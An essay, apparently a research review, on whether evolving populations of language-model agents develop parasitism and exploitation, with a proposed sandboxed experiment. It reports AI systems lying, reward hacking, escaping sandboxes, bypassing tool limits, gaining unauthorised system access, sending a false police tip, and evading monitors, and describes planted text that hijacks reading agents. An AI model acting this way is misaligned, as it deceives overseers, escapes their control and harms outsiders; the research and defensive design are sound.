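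In another experiment, agents met in pairs and lost the conversation afterwards, so a message survived only if an agent saved it in its files. A message that infects a new agent with probability *p* at each meeting spreads exponentially once carriers each meet more than 1/*p* others. Over ten hops from agent to agent, some messages kept spreading while their original content faded. One about the rights of AI systems turned into a general promise to treat the next mind as real. The messages that best preserved their content included orders to copy the text word for word.

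If the text is the organism and the agent is its host, the text fits the definition of a parasite fairly well. It uses the agent's computing time and files to reproduce, can distract the agent from its work, and cannot copy itself in an empty directory. But the researchers started each message by hand, told a language model to make it more contagious, and bred the versions that spread best, so the text did not arise by itself. It was also fragile, since a short warning in an agent's instructions gave almost complete immunity.

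Tierra's parasite, by contrast, needed a host but descended from a program that could reproduce alone. No experiment has shown a similar change in language-model agents, and no isolation test has identified a lineage of them that needs a host. In most of these experiments, there would be no such dependence to detect, because a script copies the agents, and in Pilgrim and colleagues' markets an agent would earn the same with no others present.

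*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) is closer to the older digital worlds because its models reproduce themselves. Each model has a genome, a string of text that is also a program. Running the program trains a new small model on the string. The new model then writes the string from what it has learned, and any errors are mutations. Fitness was implicit, since no experimenter scored the models. In a population of 100 with a fixed computing budget for each model, the share of offspring that were exact copies rose from 5.5 to 92 per cent over 16 generations.

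A parasite in this world could have produced more offspring by using a neighbour's trained model instead of training its own. The ancestor used 15.6 of its 40 units of computing on training, which left enough for 24 offspring at 1 unit each. A parasite that skipped training could have produced 40. But Hintze's sandbox stopped every model from reading another's files, which prevented this kind of parasitism, much as private memory does in Avida.

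### What a model already knows

If a parasite or cheat appeared among language-model agents, that would not show that selection had produced it. These models learn from human writing, which is full of fraud, free-riding, computer viruses and advice on gaming a test. Unlike Tierra's ancestor, both an agent and the model that rewrites its instructions may therefore have learned how to cheat before the experiment begins.

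Ying and colleagues report that the six models made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 per cent of sessions when they had no permission to deceive and no agent had yet revised itself. After the agents had revised themselves, the range was 90 to 98 per cent. Nearly all of the tendency to lie was present at the start, so the experiment can at most show that agents came to lie more often within a session, or more effectively.

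In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents gathered energy in a simulated world, and those built on GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being instructed to. The paper suggests that they have an intrinsic drive to reproduce. But a model trained on many texts about animals, or about simulations of this kind, might reproduce because that is what usually happens in such a setting. Selection could not have caused the first births, because there had been no earlier reproduction for it to act on.

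In biology, mutation creates new variants and selection only changes how common they become. With language models, the first appearance of a behaviour is mainly evidence about the model. Evidence for selection has to come from the behaviour spreading further than it does in a neutral control. This control accounts for the rewriting model's prior knowledge, but it cannot show that selection assembled a strategy the model did not already have.

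Replicators that have never read human text help with that, and one of Hintze's earlier runs is a small example. He chose parents in proportion to how little computation they used to train their models, on the assumption that efficient replicators were good ones. A mutant whose damaged genes left its model almost untrained used very little, and in generation 17 it filled 99 of the 100 parent slots. Its offspring could not replicate, and the population died out in the next generation. Claude Opus 5.5 had written the ancestor's code, but the mutant came from copying errors in a model that had learned only its own genome, so this exploit of the score arose without any prior knowledge of it in the population.

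## Does evidence from digital organisms apply to AI agents?

Experiments on populations of language-model agents are still few and small, so predictions about how they will evolve rely heavily on biology and on digital worlds like Tierra. In an influential paper, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI development will meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, because there are many AI systems, some do better than others, and the features of successful ones get copied. He expects competing companies and governments to adopt whichever agents work best and give them more and more decisions. He also expects those agents to be deceptive and power-seeking, because natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures and the circumstances that favour altruism, such as kinship, are unlikely to apply to advanced AI.

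The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to support this conclusion. Dog breeding also meets them, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing. Hendrycks set aside the difference between natural and artificial selection as theoretically unimportant. Boudry and Friederich agree that a population can evolve under either, but argue that the kind of selection greatly affects which traits evolve.

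### The argument of *Evolvable AI*

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels made a new case for concern in *Evolvable AI*, which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Going by the abstract, which The Living Library reprints, and the passages that their critics quote, the argument has four premises:

1. When selection arises from competition in an open environment, selfish replicators evolve cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems.
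2. AI systems are acquiring replication, heredity and variation.
3. Selection may shift from a breeder regime, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, to an ecosystem regime, in which nobody does.
4. Any control that is less than complete will then favour the variants best at evading it.

If the premises hold, AI could become dangerous well before it matches human intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a news release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, cites the rabies virus as a precedent because it manipulates mammals without any intelligence.

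Boudry answered in a blog post and then in a letter to PNAS, and the three replied in July.

### Does selfish replication reliably lead to exploitation?

Evidence from digital organisms applies to AI agents in worlds where one replicator can use another's machinery. *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* (Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg, 2021) describes an artificial chemistry that started with a single hand-designed replicator. Short parasites arose almost immediately and spread because they took less time to copy. The replicators also became shorter, then evolved a way to slow replication, which reduced the parasites' speed advantage.

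The basic version of Avida gave its programs no such access to one another, and no parasites evolved there. "Reliably" is therefore too strong unless the premise also specifies what the replicators can access. Agents would have such access if they read one another's files or drew on a shared budget, but not if a script ran them separately.

Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, accepts that Tierra produced parasites and arms races but points out that it ran inside a sandbox. The sandbox affects the danger to people outside but not what evolves inside, because Tierra's parasites exploited their neighbours and did not need to escape.

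### Can AI systems already evolve?

The evidence on replication has changed quickly. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on RepliBench, 86 tasks that cover obtaining resources, stealing model weights, copying onto new machines and staying there. They found no credible threat of self-replication, though the models succeeded at many of the components. By July 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry could cite two further experiments in *Reply to Boudry*. In one, AI systems replicated without explicit prompting, and in the other, they made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in host machines.

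They had been more cautious in their April paper, where they noted that no known agent was capable of full self-replication, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*. The two statements are compatible if "full" includes paying for computing power and keeping the copies running, which are harder than making a copy.

Evolution also needs more than copying. Boudry and Friederich observe that most computer viruses replicate without any source of variation, which makes them a marginal case of Darwinian evolution. The same applies to a model that copies its own weights perfectly. Its descendants can evolve only if something else they inherit changes, such as a prompt, a stored memory or an adapter (a small file that modifies a model's behaviour). The July reply concedes that the self-copying seen so far did not result from evolution.

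Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to check when a system has crossed this line. They would assess five properties:

- whether it can replicate or create new instances by itself
- whether prompts, memories, tools, code or other parts persist from one instance to the next
- whether anything varies them, for example by rewriting or merging
- whether rewards, benchmarks, markets or the need to survive select among the variants
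- whether it can reach outside systems such as browsers, cloud computing or robots

Tierra had the first four but lacked the fifth, access to the outside world, and it still evolved parasites. A system could therefore be evolvable without such access, which affects how much harm an evolving population could do. An assessment would be clearer if it scored evolvability and potential harm separately.

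Rana and Singh also ask for measurable thresholds, but most of the ones they list are prohibitions or safeguards, such as no autonomous acquisition of cloud computing and no unsupervised self-deployment. They give no figure for how faithful inheritance or how strong selection must be before a system counts as evolvable. Another of their proposals would require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records for prompts, memories, tools and adapters, much as Tierra's genebank recorded each genotype's parent. These records could help to supply a figure, because an auditor could use them to estimate Okasha's covariance directly, by checking whether the agents with the most successors also have successors with more of a worrying trait.

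### Is AI development more like breeding?

Biologists usually call a species domesticated if people control its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI is thoroughly domesticated by that standard. People decided to build and release GPT-5; it did not emerge from GPT-4 through competition in the wild. They add that domesticated AI is not necessarily safe, since people have also bred fighting dogs and an army might select AI systems for lethality. They claim only that selfishness need not evolve when the people doing the selecting want something else.

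Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see some current methods as "edging closer" to an ecosystem, with the Darwin Gödel Machine as a leading example. Boudry objects that its agents reproduce largely according to their scores on coding benchmarks that people chose. He is right, and the system belongs in the breeder regime. But when reproduction depends on a score, programs can get more offspring without doing the work by exploiting flaws in the scoring, as some of GenProg's programs did. Human control of reproduction makes Tierra-style parasites less likely but doesn't reduce this kind of exploitation.

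The *Evolvable AI* paper also argues that breeding AI differs from breeding animals. Farmers selected for milk or fur, which did not affect the farmers' control of the herd, whereas developers select for cognitive ability, which may help a system escape control. Boudry answers that decades of selection have made chess programs far stronger than any grandmaster but no harder to control.

Chess is a favourable example, because a chess program can act only on the board and gains nothing by evading its owner. An agent that works on a computer often meets obstacles, such as a missing permission or a failed login, and selection for finishing tasks favours skill at getting round them. The agent can use the same skill to get round restrictions. In the equation for correlated traits, the covariance between ability and evasion is probably near zero for chess programs and positive for such agents, but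 nobody has measured it.

Researchers also disagree about whether selection by many users counts as breeding. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that selection by so many users "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". They expect some platforms to select for engagement or for getting past filters, whatever the original developer wanted. Boudry thinks this is still breeding, with many breeders. He notes that medieval farmers produced their crop varieties without a central plan, and argues that varied preferences make it less likely that all AI will converge on one selfish type. He compares those who select for harmful traits to tobacco companies, which made cigarettes addictive for profit.

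The comparison supports using the word "domestication" but makes it much less reassuring. If platforms keep whichever agents get past filters, the ability to get past filters will spread, whether or not anyone calls the process blind.

Boudry and Friederich have better evidence in aviation and nuclear power, which became safer under competition because customers and regulators punished accidents. They acknowledge that AI is more opaque and can fail in more ways. An exploit that passes its tests is also harder to notice than a plane crash, because it looks like success to whoever is selecting the agents.

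### Can breeders see what they are selecting?

In their July reply, Müller and colleagues say that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, and that this is a poor way to find rare catastrophic failures. They have a point, because a failure that doesn't show up in 1,000 tests can still happen thousands of times in a million uses.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants the point but notes that breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics. Their record includes failures of this kind, however. Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene.

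Boudry attributes apparent deception in language models to their training on human text. He says a Darwinian explanation would require deceptive agents to outcompete honest ones over many generations, whereas AI companies retrain models that deceive, which puts deception at a disadvantage. Boudry and Friederich also argue that an AI must already be selfish to hide its selfishness from its selectors, so deception cannot explain where selfishness comes from.

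The organisms in Ofria's Avida experiment evolved to get past his test without having any motives to hide. Retraining has the same weakness as his rule if it acts only on the deception that testers catch. The experiment also supports Boudry and Friederich's doubt that designers would fail to respond to a gradual change. Ofria noticed the rising copying rates and eventually stopped them, although he had only one number to watch and knew what it should be.

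### Control that selects for escape

Boudry accepts that imperfect control selects for agents that evade it. Just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria, attempts to delete self-replicating agents would favour those that are hardest to delete. Szathmáry's institute concludes that human control over AI reproduction must be "absolute and complete".

To control escaped agents, defenders only need to ensure that every variant that arises leaves fewer than one surviving copy per agent on average. Suppose each agent makes two copies before it stops running, and defenders delete 90 per cent of ordinary copies. Each agent then leaves 0.2 survivors on average, and the population dies out. Now suppose one copy in 1,000 carries a change that makes it harder to find. If defenders delete only 40 per cent of these copies, each leaves 1.2 survivors on average and the new type tends to spread. If they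 delete 60 per cent, each leaves 0.8 and the new type also dies out, although its share of the population rises for a while.

In the same example, preventing escapes reduces the number of evasive copies far more than deleting ordinary copies faster. Starting from 1,000 escaped agents, the ordinary type makes about 2,500 copies before it disappears, and two or three of those are evasive. Raising the deletion rate for ordinary copies from 90 to 99 per cent lowers the total only to about 2,040. Starting from 10 agents instead of 1,000 cuts the expected number of evasive copies a hundredfold.

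Escaped agents might also reproduce badly at first. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of domestic animals and plants that returned to the wild, reports that domestication can limit an organism's ability to thrive there, but that many lineages have done so anyway.

Both sides agree that AI systems reproducing without human control, with heritable variation and competition for resources, would be a serious threat, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. They disagree about how close this threat is and how much harm it would do. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying action when the harm could be irreversible. Boudry replies that the principle ignores the benefits a society gives up by being cautious, as in the opposition to nuclear power.

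He also expects a long arms race rather than a catastrophe, partly because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Digital evidence supports this only when compartments or spatial patterns limit the parasites' spread. Hickinbotham and colleagues write that without them, parasites in models of early life would cause extinction, and Takeuchi and Hogeweg's results for well-mixed populations support this. Agents on the internet are more like a well-mixed population, since distance barely limits whom they can reach.

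Ramsey and Tao (2026) claim that the danger does not come from selfishness. One precedent in *Evolvable AI*, as reported by The Brighter Side of News, fits this view. Cyanobacteria did not target other microbes, but the oxygen they released made much of the planet hostile to earlier forms of life. On a smaller scale, Tierra's parasite 0045aaa harmed its hosts only by crowding them out. Evidence that breeding makes AI docile is only partly reassuring, because a docile system that copies itself too efficiently could still use up what others need.

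### How agents differ from digital organisms

Even if the premises hold for programs in general, language-model agents differ from Tierra's organisms in ways that could change the outcome.

Digital organisms have had far more chances than language-model agents to find an exploit by accident. Lenski's Avida populations produced over 12 million genotypes each, whereas the market experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues involved 1,751 agents in total. Even in Tierra, 1,751 births would probably not be enough to produce the 45-instruction parasite. Exploitation that depends on a rare accident is therefore less likely in a small population.

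Parasitism can evolve in far fewer than the millions of rounds of selection that Boudry says selfish drives would take, though Boudry may be right about drives. Tierra's population turned over about once every 300,000 executed instructions, and parasites appeared within the first few million instructions, or roughly ten generations. Hyperparasites, which had wiped out the parasites by 550 million instructions, took up to about 1,800 generations to evolve.

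Variation also arises differently in the two systems. Mutation in digital organisms is random, while a language model that rewrites an agent can read the code, guess what will raise the score and change many lines at once. It can therefore cross gaps that usually stop random mutation, such as the one in Lenski's experiment, where a mutation halved a program's fitness just before EQU evolved. This makes exploits of a score more likely, but it may make parasites that arise through damage less likely, because a model asked to improve a program would probably repair the kind of fault that produced 0045aaa. However, if the model had information that a neighbour already offered some function, it might delete the program's own copy as redundant. It is not known whether such repairs or deletions are more common.

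Language-model agents can also inherit much more data than digital organisms do. Tierra's ancestor had a genome of 400 bits. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, each network inherits a 100-bit genotype that encodes its design, then learns its connection strengths from scratch. A 500-word prompt is about 24,000 bits as plain text, and it has no effect without a pretrained model, which may have billions of parameters.

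Tierra's parasite reproduced faster by leaving out code that was slow to copy. Language-model agents are less likely to produce parasites of this kind, because copying a prompt takes almost no time and agents that share one model cannot lose the abilities stored in it. They are more likely to cheat or game a test, because the model may be able to do both before selection starts. Because the agents share a model, a message that takes over one will also often work on others built the same way.

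Agents can pass traits to one another as well as to their successors. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens when innovations spread freely between lineages. But such spread also makes parasitic text more likely, even in a population where agents themselves never become parasites. Text that passes only from parent to offspring does best when its carrier thrives, whereas text that passes between neighbours can spread even if it ruins the carrier's work, as some of the messages in *Mind Viruses* did.

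Finally, an organism in Tierra cannot look ahead, so each step towards an exploit has to be viable by itself. An agent may be able to plan an exploit, hold back while it suspects a test, and change its approach without waiting for a mutation, which makes it more likely to evade a known check. But the agents it exploits can also plan, remember who cheated, refuse to deal with cheaters and warn others. The host 0080aaa could do none of this when a parasite ran its code. It is unknown whether foresight increases or reduces exploitation across a whole population, and results from the donor game suggest that this may depend on the model as much as on the rules.

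## Building a world for language-model agents in which exploitation can evolve

No published experiment has shown language-model agents evolving a parasite. To find out whether one would evolve, a researcher needs to build a world whose rules allow parasites and run it where it can't harm anything outside. Most of the design can come from experiments with digital organisms. Some of the rules from those experiments suit agents unchanged, others need altering, and one old concern mostly no longer applies.

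### Access to another agent's work

Tierra's parasites needed permission to run their neighbours' code. Among agents that survive by submitting answers, exploitation can begin as soon as they can read one another's folders, because a copied answer earns as much as one the agent worked out itself.

The world should keep Tierra's ban on overwriting and extend it to the correct answers and the record of payments, which agents also shouldn't be able to read. Otherwise the easiest way for agents to get paid may be to tamper with the grading, as some of GenProg's programs did.

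Reading is riskier for agents than it was in Tierra, where a program could examine another's code without running it. A language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text, so an agent that reads a neighbour's answer may also act on a sentence planted in it. Suppose a solver adds a request for readers to save the solver's instructions in their own notes. A copier that obeyed would use its own budget to spread the solver's text, much as a parasite in Tierra copied the hyperparasite whose code it had entered. Tierra's rule on access therefore needs altering for agents, because an agent can influence others that read its text.

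### Copiers and solvers

The numbers in this example are invented. A task pays 1,000 tokens, which agents spend on computing. Solving the task costs 800, so a solver keeps 200. Looking in one other agent's folder costs 50. In each round, an agent has time either to look or to solve.

If a fraction *x* of the agents are solvers and a copier opens a folder at random, it finds an answer with probability *x*. On average it earns 1000*x* − 50. The two ways of living pay the same when

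1000*x* − 50 = 200, or *x* = 0.25.

The balance is stable because copying spreads when solvers are more common and solving spreads when they are rarer. A copier averages 350 tokens when 40 per cent of agents are solvers, but only 50 when 10 per cent are. A population of copiers alone would lose 50 tokens per agent on every task until it went bankrupt. At the balance everyone earns 200, the same as if nobody copied, so copying brings the population no lasting gain. Pilgrim and colleagues used 20 agents, but only five of them would be solvers at the balance, and bad luck could wipe those out, so several hundred agents would be safer.

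The number of answers a copier can reach matters as much as the number of tokens each action uses. If a copier has time to open a second folder when the first is empty, for another 50 tokens, the equilibrium share of solvers falls from 25 to about 16 per cent. If all answers go up on one public noticeboard, a copier earns 950 tokens as long as a single solver remains, so solvers decline until almost none are left. Tierra's search limit prevented this kind of collapse, and limiting the number of folders an agent can open would do the same.

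The experimenter can also charge a fee, *f*, for each copied answer. A lone copier among solvers nearly always finds an answer and earns 950 − *f*, so it does better than the solvers only if *f* is below 750. If it is, the balance between copiers and solvers depends on who receives the fee.

| Fee per copied answer | Solvers at the balance if the system keeps the fee | Solvers at the balance if the solver receives it |
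|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 250 | 33% | 50% |
| 500 | 50% | 75% |
| 750 | 100% | 100% |

If the system keeps the fee, a copier earns (1000 − *f*)*x* − 50 on average and a solver still earns 200. If solvers receive the fee, each sells an average of 1 − *x* answers per task, which adds (1 − *x*)*f* to its income. Copiers and solvers then earn the same amount when *x* = 0.25 + *f*/1000. With a fee of 250, that amount is 325, compared with 200 when the system keeps the fee.

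A copier that pays the solver for what it uses is a customer rather than a parasite, and both sides are better off. A researcher looking for parasites should therefore have the system keep any fee that copiers pay, and one who wants to know when parasitism turns into trade should have the fee go to the solvers.

### Copiers that can still solve

The time limit in this example prevents an agent from looking first and solving the task only if it finds nothing. Without the limit, such an agent would keep 950 tokens when the look succeeded and 150 when it failed, an average of 150 + 800*x*. That is 200(1 − *x*) tokens more than the pure copier keeps, and it is more than the solver keeps whenever more than one agent in 16 is a solver.

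Ray distinguished obligate parasites, which cannot reproduce alone, from facultative ones, which can but exploit others when they get the chance. Tierra's first parasites were obligate. A language-model agent has little to gain from becoming obligate, because its ability to solve tasks lies mostly in the shared model. A charge for keeping the tools needed to solve tasks could change this, but at these token rates it would have to exceed about 187 tokens per task to give pure copiers an advantage, leaving solvers less than 13 of their 200 tokens.

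Opportunists are therefore the more likely outcome when agents can switch freely between copying and solving. An experimenter who wants to see dependence evolve has to make switching difficult, but exploitation can evolve without that restriction.

### Survival without a ranking

Pilgrim and colleagues used a script that ranked agents by profit to choose parents. An experimenter can remove that ranking by making agents pay for their own offspring. In the copier example, a copy might cost 1,000 tokens, which would become the newborn's starting balance. A solver could afford one after five tasks. An agent would die when it ran out of tokens or when a newborn needed its place in a full world, and no part of the system would compare agents.

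The experimenter would still choose the prices, as Avida's experimenters chose the rewards for logic functions, so this rule also carries over only in part. But the experimenter would not set how much a copier earns, because that depends on how many solvers there are. Ray made the same point about Tierra using algae in the ancient sea. At first, an alga's success depended on how efficiently it turned sunlight into new cells. Once some algae began to engulf others, it also depended on catching cells or avoiding capture.

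Ray also quotes the theorist Peter Cariani's warning that systems which evolve their own criteria of success "would not be useful for accomplishing our purposes", because those criteria may come to differ from their makers'. Such a difference is acceptable in an experiment on exploitation, but it is a good reason not to use the resulting agents for practical work.

### Variation that rarely breaks the agent

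Ray worried that almost any mutation would break a program, but this is much less of a problem when a language model rewrites prompts. Pilgrim and colleagues let the model restructure a prompt, add or remove sentences and constraints, and change its framing. Their agents submitted an answer on every one of 15,000 turns at a task. Many of the answers were wrong, but no rewrite left an agent unable to act.

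This result applies to prompts more than to agents in general. The system supplied the tool for submitting answers, so no rewrite could damage it. But agents that inherit code can break, so the Darwin Gödel Machine added a new agent to its archive only after checking that the agent could still edit code.

Robust variation also has a drawback for this experiment, because a rewriting model would tend to repair the kind of damage that produced Tierra's first parasite. Waiting for rare accidents is impractical too, because every turn in an agent experiment takes a call to a large model. Ray's laptop executed over 12 million instructions an hour, so a Tierra run could reach its first parasites within an hour. One solution is to let the model rewrite most offspring while a script deletes a random sentence or tool from the rest. Because the deletions are random, any dependence that begins with one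 of them does not begin with the model's knowledge of how to cheat.

As in Pilgrim and colleagues' market, the rewriting model should not have access to the prices, balances or payment rule. Otherwise it could infer that copying is profitable and write a copier on the first day.

### Opponents that can respond

In Tierra and Avida, hosts and parasites could adapt to each other. Agents should be able to do the same, so both sides should evolve in the same run, and each should have some means of attack and defence. A solver might hide its folder, post a false answer as a decoy or change where it stores its work. But the copier example shows that letting both sides evolve is not enough.

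Defence spreads only if exploitation harms the individual that is exploited. In the example, a copier takes nothing from the solver it copies. If a solver could hide its answer by using 20 tokens, it would end up with 180 while its neighbours had 200, so hiding would die out however many copiers there were.

The experimenter could arrange this by taking 100 tokens from a solver's reward each time someone copies its answer. At the new balance, about one agent in six is a solver, and each solver loses about 83 tokens per task to copying. Hiding an answer takes only 20 tokens, so selection can favour it. As hidden answers become common, a copier that can find them gains an advantage. Without a rule like this, an experiment could run for a long time and produce copiers but no arms race.

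### Records, and how to show that a copier is a parasite

Besides each genotype's code and parent, Tierra's genebank recorded when the genotype arose, how many instructions it executed and how many errors it made in its first two reproductions, and the search limit and scheduler setting in force at the time. An equivalent record for an agent would include its full inherited text, its parent, its date of birth, its income and spending, whose folders it opened, and the prices in force at the time. Prompts are easier to read than machine code, so a researcher can often see at a glance what changed between parent and offspring.

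The genebank can be reused with two additions. First, it should save a new version of an agent each time the agent changes, because a record made at birth would miss later revisions. Rana and Singh point to Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its prompt, memory, skills and subagents during one continuous run. Second, an agent that adopts text from a neighbour passes on material from more than one source, so the record has to be a network instead of a family tree.

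With such records, a researcher can test whether a lineage has become parasitic. In the isolation test, the researcher gives one agent's inherited text to a new agent and runs that agent alone. In the copier example, with the time limit in place, a solver gains 200 tokens per task and soon has enough to reproduce. A pure copier loses 50 per task, so it uses up a starting balance of 1,000 in 20 tasks. A language model's behavior varies from run to run, so the researcher should repeat the test many times.

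The researcher then runs the failed copier again beside some solvers, to check that it isn't just broken. If it reproduces, and the record of payments shows nothing going back to the solvers, it is a parasite. The researcher should run the same test on its ancestors. If a distant ancestor could live alone and the copier cannot, the lineage lost its independence at some point, and testing the generations in between would show where. An opportunist would pass the isolation test, as Tierra's hyperparasite did, so the researcher would have to find it through the record of opened folders.

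None of this proves that selection made copying common, because training may already have made the model likely to copy. A neutral control can separate the two explanations. It keeps the same open folders, rewriting and numbers of births and deaths, but makes survival and reproduction random. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that copiers rise from nothing to 20 per cent of the population in the control and to 75 per cent in the real runs. The model's own tendencies could explain the 20 per cent, and selection is the best explanation for the other 55 points.

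Two details of Pilgrim and colleagues' method are worth keeping. They gave every condition the same sequence of problems, so that no condition could do better by getting easier problems. They also treated each run, rather than each agent, as one observation, because agents in a run are related. A run with 300 copiers descended from one ancestor therefore counts as one case of copiers taking over.

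Varying the fee tests whether payoffs cause copying to spread more precisely than a comparison with the control alone. If they do, the share of solvers should rise with the fee roughly as in the table, and copiers should become rare once the fee passes 750. Changing the fee should make no difference in the control. If a population kept copying at a fee of 800, the cause would be the model's habits rather than the payoffs.

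### Loopholes that replace one another

Ofria's organisms got round his first two fixes in Avida, and developers of language models still face the same problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training in which a model found ways to earn rewards without doing the task. It piled on disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. By spring 2026 the company was producing training environments faster than it could check them, and new loopholes were appearing faster than it could fix them. In April it froze all changes for about a month and flagged over 10 per cent of the environments in use for various faults. Some loopholes still survived because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

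These models changed through training rather than through births and deaths in a population, but the pattern is the same, and we should expect it in a world of evolving agents.

In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training after a model developed an unwanted behaviour, returned to a version from before the behaviour appeared, and changed the environments before continuing. Similarly, an experimenter who finds a loophole in a population of agents should fix it and restart from saved ancestors that predate the exploit. Otherwise the population will still be full of agents adapted to the old flaw, some of which may need only one rewrite to exploit another.

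It also helps to write down before the run what agents may do to one another. In the copier example, taking a neighbour's answer is part of the experiment, while changing an account balance is a fault to repair. Without such a list, an experimenter may be tempted to decide afterwards which surprises were discoveries and which were bugs.

### Keeping the world closed

Ray evolved his programs on a virtual machine mainly to avoid creating computer viruses that could evolve. He thought organisms confined this way were no more dangerous than a word processor's text file.

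Tierra's language had no instruction for acting on anything outside the soup. A language-model agent is also text, but real software can carry out its output as commands. An agent with a web browser or a command line can therefore act on outside systems in many ways, even from inside a virtual machine if that machine can reach them.

In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. An outside company's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, though the models had been told it was not. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the set-up of the environment. OpenAI had disclosed a harder case, in which models escaped from a sealed environment through a previously unknown flaw.

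Less dramatic actions can also reach real people. Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, obtaining data that required a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies, though the company found the effects minimal. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that one model sent the police a false tip about a homicide while making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic then suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits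 During Internal Tests* (2026).

Nobody had bred these models to get around obstacles on the web. A population under selection could be worse, because any agent that earned more by reaching outside the experiment would leave more offspring. An experiment on the evolution of exploitation therefore should not run on the live internet.

The closest equivalent to Ray's virtual machine is a world with very few commands. Agents in the copier example need to open a folder, submit an answer, pay a fee and buy a copy, and the experimenter can write each command to change only the simulated files and accounts. Arithmetic tasks don't require a browser or a command line. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the world needs one connection to the outside. Anthropic recommends allowing no other connections, keeping the keys to this one outside the environment, and having testers check the arrangement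 before every evaluation. It also recommends having the model try to escape beforehand, offline and under close supervision.

Running a model with downloadable weights on a machine with no network removes even that connection. Downloadable weights also guard against obsolescence, another of Ray's reasons for using a virtual machine. An experiment on a hosted model can't be repeated exactly once the developer withdraws the model, but a researcher can keep a copy of the weights.

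Selection creates difficulties that ordinary evaluations do not have. Anthropic advises writing boundaries in the prompt as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false. In an evolving population, these instructions must be kept outside the inherited text, or a rewrite may delete them. Anthropic also advises checking that every task can be solved, because agents facing an impossible task often look for a workaround. In a market, agents that solve the tasks must also be able to make a profit, or only those that found a workaround will survive.

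Agents should inherit only text, and the model's weights should stay fixed. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that could be gamed, and in simulations the model then tried to break out of its sandbox and tamper with its own reward. That training changed the model itself, whereas habits stored in prompts and notes disappear when the experimenter deletes the files. Rana and Singh suggest adding signed agent variants that can be revoked. Signatures would let the system refuse to run any agent not produced by its own copying command.

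Monitoring needs the most care. Anthropic built a monitor that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person, and it modified the version used in training to avoid teaching models to evade the monitor. In an evolving population, a monitor that removed only the agents it caught would select for evasion, since the agents it missed would survive and reproduce. It should instead stop the whole run at the first attempt it detects, so that no agent gains from a neighbour's removal. The experimenter should then restart from the original founders, because the survivors may include agents that had already evaded the monitor.
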